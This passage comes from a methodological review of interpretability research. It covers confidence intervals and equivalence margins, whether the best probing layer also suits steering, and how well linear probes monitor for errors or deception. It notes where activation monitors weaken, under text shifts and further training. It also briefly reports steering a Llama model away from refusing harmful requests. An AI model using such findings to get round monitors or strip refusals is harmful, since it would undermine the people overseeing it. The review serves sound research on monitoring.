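The same problem occurs wherever measurements share a source. Aamir and Bin Adil tested each question several times with different kinds of objection from the user, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than individual exchanges. In Henry's data, the 17 concepts also recur across models with nearly the same texts. A flaw in one concept's texts could therefore affect all 29 models, and a model-level test wouldn't detect it. Resampling both models and concepts would account for this.

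### When does "not significant" mean "no effect"?

A large p-value can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study is too small to detect it. The site-matched control's p-value of 0.456 can't distinguish between these, and the model-level interval in the table above is wide enough to include a real advantage for either side.

To claim that two layers are equivalent, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval is within that margin. If the margin were a win rate between 45% and 55%, the site-matched result wouldn't establish equivalence, because its interval extends past both limits. The result shows no advantage for the handoff layers, but it doesn't rule one out.

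Henry did set such a margin when he compared two kinds of probe at the same layer. He counted them as practically equivalent if their average difference in AUROC was below 0.01 and the 95% interval stayed within ±0.02. At the handoff layer, difference of means outperformed delta-PCA by 0.0071, with an interval from 0.0033 to 0.0111. The difference is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the two probes are practically equivalent by his rule.

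By the same rule, the peak and handoff layers are equivalent for reading a concept, because the differences and intervals reported earlier meet both conditions. Henry doesn't make this claim, and he set the margin for comparing kinds of probe, not layers. The test was also easy to pass because many of the probes were close to perfect.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they know the results, because conclusions can depend heavily on it. In his framework paper, Henry compares ablation near weak peaks with ablation at layers far from any peak. Effects reached a threshold of 5 percentage points 1.7 times as often near the weak peaks, and a threshold of 50 points about 20 times as often.

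Confidence intervals also help when an effect appears in one model but not another. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction associated with giving in to the user and measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Change in switching, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
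| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The paper concludes that the ablation worked in the 7-billion-parameter model and did nothing in the other two. The interval for the Llama model excludes a reduction as large as the 7-billion-parameter model's 4.8 points, but the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't, so the effect there could be just as large.

Even a measured success rate of zero has a confidence interval. If an intervention fails in all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 11.6% at the usual 95% level. After 300 failures with no successes, the limit is 1.2%. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports such intervals for its later tests and calls a zero a "bounded negative" only if the experiment passes several checks. For example, the model must answer enough questions correctly without any intervention, and the intervention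 must be strong enough to measurably change the output. If a check fails, the paper doesn't count the zero as evidence either way.

A positive control tests the method on an effect known to exist. Aamir and Bin Adil used their method to find a direction that separates conversations in which the user objects from those in which the user doesn't. The method achieved an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models, which rules out a completely broken procedure. But whether the user objected is obvious from the text, so this result doesn't show that the method could find a subtler direction. A stronger positive control for a comparison of layers would be to add a known advantage of, say, 5 points at the chosen layers and check how often the analysis detects it.

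The measure must also be able to change. Huang's model got none of its arithmetic questions right before any ablation, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which could still fall.

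## Does the best layer for a test remain best for monitoring and steering?

The best layer for a test often does not remain best for monitoring and steering. A layer where probes detect a concept almost perfectly can be a poor place to steer the model, and the best depth for steering depends on the measure of success. Late layers work best for changing a single next word, but in a benchmark of longer answers, the earlier of two layers did better. For monitoring, the choice among the best few layers seems to matter less than the choice of model and training text. There is little direct evidence on whether a chosen layer stays best when the text changes.

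### What each use requires

To detect a concept in new text, a researcher only needs a probe that ranks texts correctly.

A monitor reads a deployed model's activations as the model runs and flags signs of deception, errors or harmful requests. The text the model processes will differ from the probe's training examples. A monitor is useful only if it catches problems that the model's output doesn't already reveal.

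Steering adds a direction to the activations,

h′ = h + αu

where α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run on the result. Success means that the output changes as intended and otherwise stays sensible.

A later layer can be better for one use and worse for another. Near the end of the model, the activation at the last token may mostly encode the next word. This helps with changing that word but not with detecting whether the model is being deceptive. A late intervention also leaves few layers to build on the change or undo it.

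In an invented example, a model's output step scores each word by multiplying the activation by that word's weights, which are (1, 0, 0) for "London" and (0, 1, 0) for "Paris". After "Big Ben is located in", the final activation is (3, 1, 0), so London scores 3 and Paris scores 1. If these are the only two words, Paris has a probability of 12%.

At a late layer, the average difference between Paris prompts and London prompts might be (−2, 2, 0). Adding it gives (1, 3, 0) and raises the probability of "Paris" to 88%. At a middle layer, the difference might instead be (0, 0, 2). A probe there can separate the two classes perfectly, but adding this vector doesn't directly change either word's score. It changes the output only if a later layer uses the third dimension to raise the score of "Paris" relative to "London".

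### Predicting where steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* turns this idea into a measurement. At each layer, it applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the activations, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, called the logit lens, needs no training. The paper then records how often the top-scoring word is the correct answer.

In the paper, the steering vector for an answer such as "Spanish" is the average activation over prompts with that answer minus the average over prompts with other answers. The steering experiment adds this vector to the activations on those other prompts and measures how much the probability of "Spanish" rises.

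Logit-lens accuracy predicts which concepts can be steered. The paper tested 24 concept families, each with two one-word answers such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models. The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from easy cases, where accuracy and steering effects are both near zero. Among families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in two Qwen models and a Llama model, but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

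Logit-lens accuracy also predicts which layer to steer at. Across a model's layers, the paper reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between this accuracy and steering effect, mainly from five broader families, such as arithmetic and geography.

For four of the five families, steering worked much better at the recommended layer than at the middle layer, which the paper describes as the standard choice. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering at layer 13 raised the target word's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other families. Steering at the recommended layers raised it by 0.157 to 0.386 for every family except geography, where the recommended layer was the model's last and the rise was only 0.003. In a separate demonstration, steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 changed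 nothing.

But the recommended layers are also much deeper than the middle one. The paper includes results for a fixed rule that always steers at the second-to-last layer, which helps separate the two factors. In the table below, the recommended layer is the one with the highest logit-lens accuracy, excluding the last layer.

| Family | Best of all layers | Recommended layer | Second-to-last layer | Layer with the most accurate trained probe |
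|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not reported |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not reported |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The fixed rule achieves 97% of the recommended layers' average effect. In this model, most of the advantage over the middle layer comes from steering at a late layer, and the concept-specific measure adds little. The individual figures are rough, partly because the directions for analogies and word changes come from only three and four prompts with the target answer, respectively. Another table in the paper also gives the effect for sequences at the same layer as 0.157, not 0.350.

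The paper's statistical adjustment for depth is less informative than this comparison because it removes only a straight-line effect. The adjusted correlations ranged from 0.37 for geography to 0.87 for sequences, but logit-lens accuracy is zero in all five families up to layer 15 and then rises sharply. If accuracy and steering effect were both 0 up to layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 on, their adjusted correlation would be exactly 1, even if depth alone caused both jumps. Among layers where logit-lens accuracy was above zero, it still correlated with steering, while layer index alone didn't separate effective from ineffective layers, which is a better sign that accuracy adds information beyond depth.

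### Accurate probes at poor steering layers

The last column of the table is for the layer chosen with a logistic-regression probe. For sequences, steering at that layer gave about 1% of the best possible effect, although the probe's accuracy was above 93% at every layer.

That accuracy isn't strong evidence that the early layers encoded the answer, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate these from the rest, as the paper implies, a classifier that labelled every prompt "other" would be right 98% of the time. The result is still a reason not to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy.

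The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, read answers more accurately but led to worse choices of steering layer. It raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. Steering at the layers selected with it achieved 100% of the best steering effect for geography, but only 8% for analogies and −2% for arithmetic. The paper attributes this to steering acting through the model's own output matrix, without the trained correction. Similarly, Jiang's ablations did the most damage at an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate.

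Steering at the middle layer sometimes works. In the same paper, steering Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from refusing harmful requests worked at layers 8 to 15 of 16, including the middle. Refusal shapes a whole reply, so later layers probably have to turn it into particular words. The paper's main test measures only the probability of one word, which favours layers where the direction already points towards that word. The test also adds the difference between averages without rescaling it, so adding a larger multiple at the middle layer might have worked.

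### Steering longer answers

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested both detection and steering at layers 10 and 20 of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B (38% and 77% of its depth) and layers 20 and 31 of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B (48% and 74%), with 500 concepts for each layer. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out passages. For steering, the model wrote answers of up to 128 tokens, and another language model rated whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low. The researchers chose each concept's steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

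| Model | Method | Detection, earlier layer | Detection, later layer | Steering, earlier layer | Steering, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
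| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained linear probe | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ReFT-r1 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 0.940 | 0.943 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With difference of means, moving to the later layer hardly affects detection in Gemma-2-2B but lowers the steering score by 40%. In Gemma-2-9B, detection falls slightly and the steering score falls by 51%. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering. In Gemma-2-2B, it detects concepts better at the later layer but steers better at the earlier one.

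The concepts differ between layers, but harder concepts in the later layers are unlikely to explain the drop in steering. Prompting doesn't involve choosing a layer, so its scores are a check on the concepts' difficulty. They are nearly the same in both columns or slightly higher in the later one.

Steering depends on the kind of direction as well as the layer. Averaged over the four layers, difference-of-means directions and trained probes detect concepts almost equally well (0.942 and 0.940), but difference-of-means directions score higher on steering (0.239 versus 0.098).

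In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 10 beat steering at layer 20 in this benchmark, whereas the single-word test found no effect at layer 13 and the largest effects at layers 22 to 24. The two tests used different versions of the model and different concepts, and only Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept. The difference in tasks may matter most. Steering towards one word at a late layer is enough to change the next token, but a fluent answer about a concept needs many different words, which later layers have to produce. Neither test proves this explanation. The benchmark also tested only two layers per model, too few to locate the best layer or separate the effect of depth from that of a layer's other properties.

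### Henry's two pilots

Henry acknowledges that it is partly circular to remove the separation between two classes and then score the ablation by the separation that remains. He also summarises a behavioural pilot that avoids this problem by measuring how ablating a direction at a single layer affects the model's next-token predictions. In 27 of 28 models, the effect was specific to the concept's direction. However, ablating at the peak layer did not outperform ablating at matched control layers by more than chance could explain.

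The directions affect what the model predicts, but the pilot gives no reason to prefer intervening where the separation score peaks. This fits the site-matched result for handoff layers, although the pilot didn't test those layers. Henry's summary doesn't give the size of the difference or a confidence interval, so the peak could still have a modest advantage.

Henry had also predicted that ablation in the middle of a segment would give the most suppression for the least damage to unrelated text, but this prediction failed. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, damage was lowest at late layers. Someone who wants few side effects may therefore prefer a later layer even if an earlier one suppresses the concept just as well.

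The other pilot steered sentiment in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Henry mentions it as an open question rather than a finding. In shallow and middle segments, the direction from the end of the segment was the strongest intervention at a single point. In the deep segment, a single fixed direction had almost no effect, while using a different direction at each layer to follow the concept's rotation had the strongest effect in the pilot.

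If this holds up, the best sites for ablation and steering can be very different, because the deepest site was nearly always the most effective for ablation. But the pilot covered one concept in one model, and nobody independently confirmed that the text was still coherent at the strongest setting. The stronger effect could also come from the larger total intervention, since steering at every layer of a segment changes more sites than steering at one. Henry's first depth-matched control had a similar problem because it compared several ablations with one.

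### Monitoring for errors

An error monitor should add information beyond the model's own confidence, which is already available from its output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each next token. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 when output confidence and the length of the activation vector were held constant. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the correlation on average.

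Raw probe scores can therefore favour the wrong layer for a monitor. A layer might score highest because it most clearly reflects the model's confidence, while another layer contains more information that isn't in the output. The paper also controlled for a small neural network that predicted errors from the last layer's activations. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation at layer 8 of 12 fell to 0.140 but didn't disappear, so this layer still contained information that the last-layer predictor missed.

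The paper chose layers mostly from the first 80% of each model, using the score with confidence held constant. In 12 models with a usable signal, the best layer ranged from 18% to 81% of the model's depth, with a median of about two thirds. The paper didn't control for depth, but it wasn't testing whether its selection rule finds special layers. The choice of layer sometimes made little difference. In the smallest GPT-2, a probe scored 0.282 at the last layer and 0.288 at the best layer.

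In some models, no layer works well for monitoring errors. Pythia-1.4B scored only about 0.1 at every layer, although ablation had worked better at Henry's handoff layers than at the peak layers for all 17 concepts in that model. A model can therefore have a clear best layer for ablating concepts without having a good one for monitoring errors.

Further training can also remove the signal. Pythia-1.4B scored 0.314 early in training and 0.106 at the end, so a developer who updates a deployed model should retest the monitor rather than assume the same layer still works.

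### When the text changes

A layer chosen on one dataset may not be the best on another, even when both contain the same kind of text. In the error-monitoring paper, the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B was chosen using validation data, but the last layer scored higher on separate test data (0.104 against 0.088). Both scores are so low that the difference has little practical importance. The best layer for detecting hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B also varied between datasets, as described earlier.

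The error-monitoring paper also tested a larger shift by applying probes trained on Wikipedia text to question answering without further training. When the probe flagged 20% of answers, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because flagging a random 20% of answers would catch about one in five of any group of errors. The probes' layers were also chosen in advance, so the result doesn't show whether another layer would have worked better on the new task.

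Changing the training text can affect a probe's score much more than moving to a neighbouring layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on general web text scored −0.029 and one trained on Wikipedia scored 0.255, a gap far larger than the differences between each model's top few layers.

AXBENCH includes a milder shift, since its test data contains hard cases, missing from the training data, that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference-of-means probe was more accurate at the earlier layer and the trained linear probe at the later one, so the better layer for detecting concepts in unfamiliar text may depend on the kind of probe.

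For deception and harmful requests, it is unclear whether the layer that is best on training data stays best when the data shifts. Training scores may offer little guidance. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's layers scored nearly the same, which gives no reason to expect layer 12, the one they chose, to perform better than layer 20 on a new kind of deception.

To test this directly, a researcher would score probes from every layer on both the original and the new text, with a control for depth. In an invented example, a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.99 at layer 14 and 0.98 at layer 22 on the original text, but 0.84 and 0.90 on the new text. Keeping layer 14 would give an AUROC 0.06 lower on the new text than switching to layer 22. If a depth-matched control at layer 23 also scores 0.90 on the new text, the advantage comes from that region of the model rather than from layer 22 in particular.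 Choosing the best layer on one half of the new texts and measuring its advantage over the original layer on the other half avoids selection bias.
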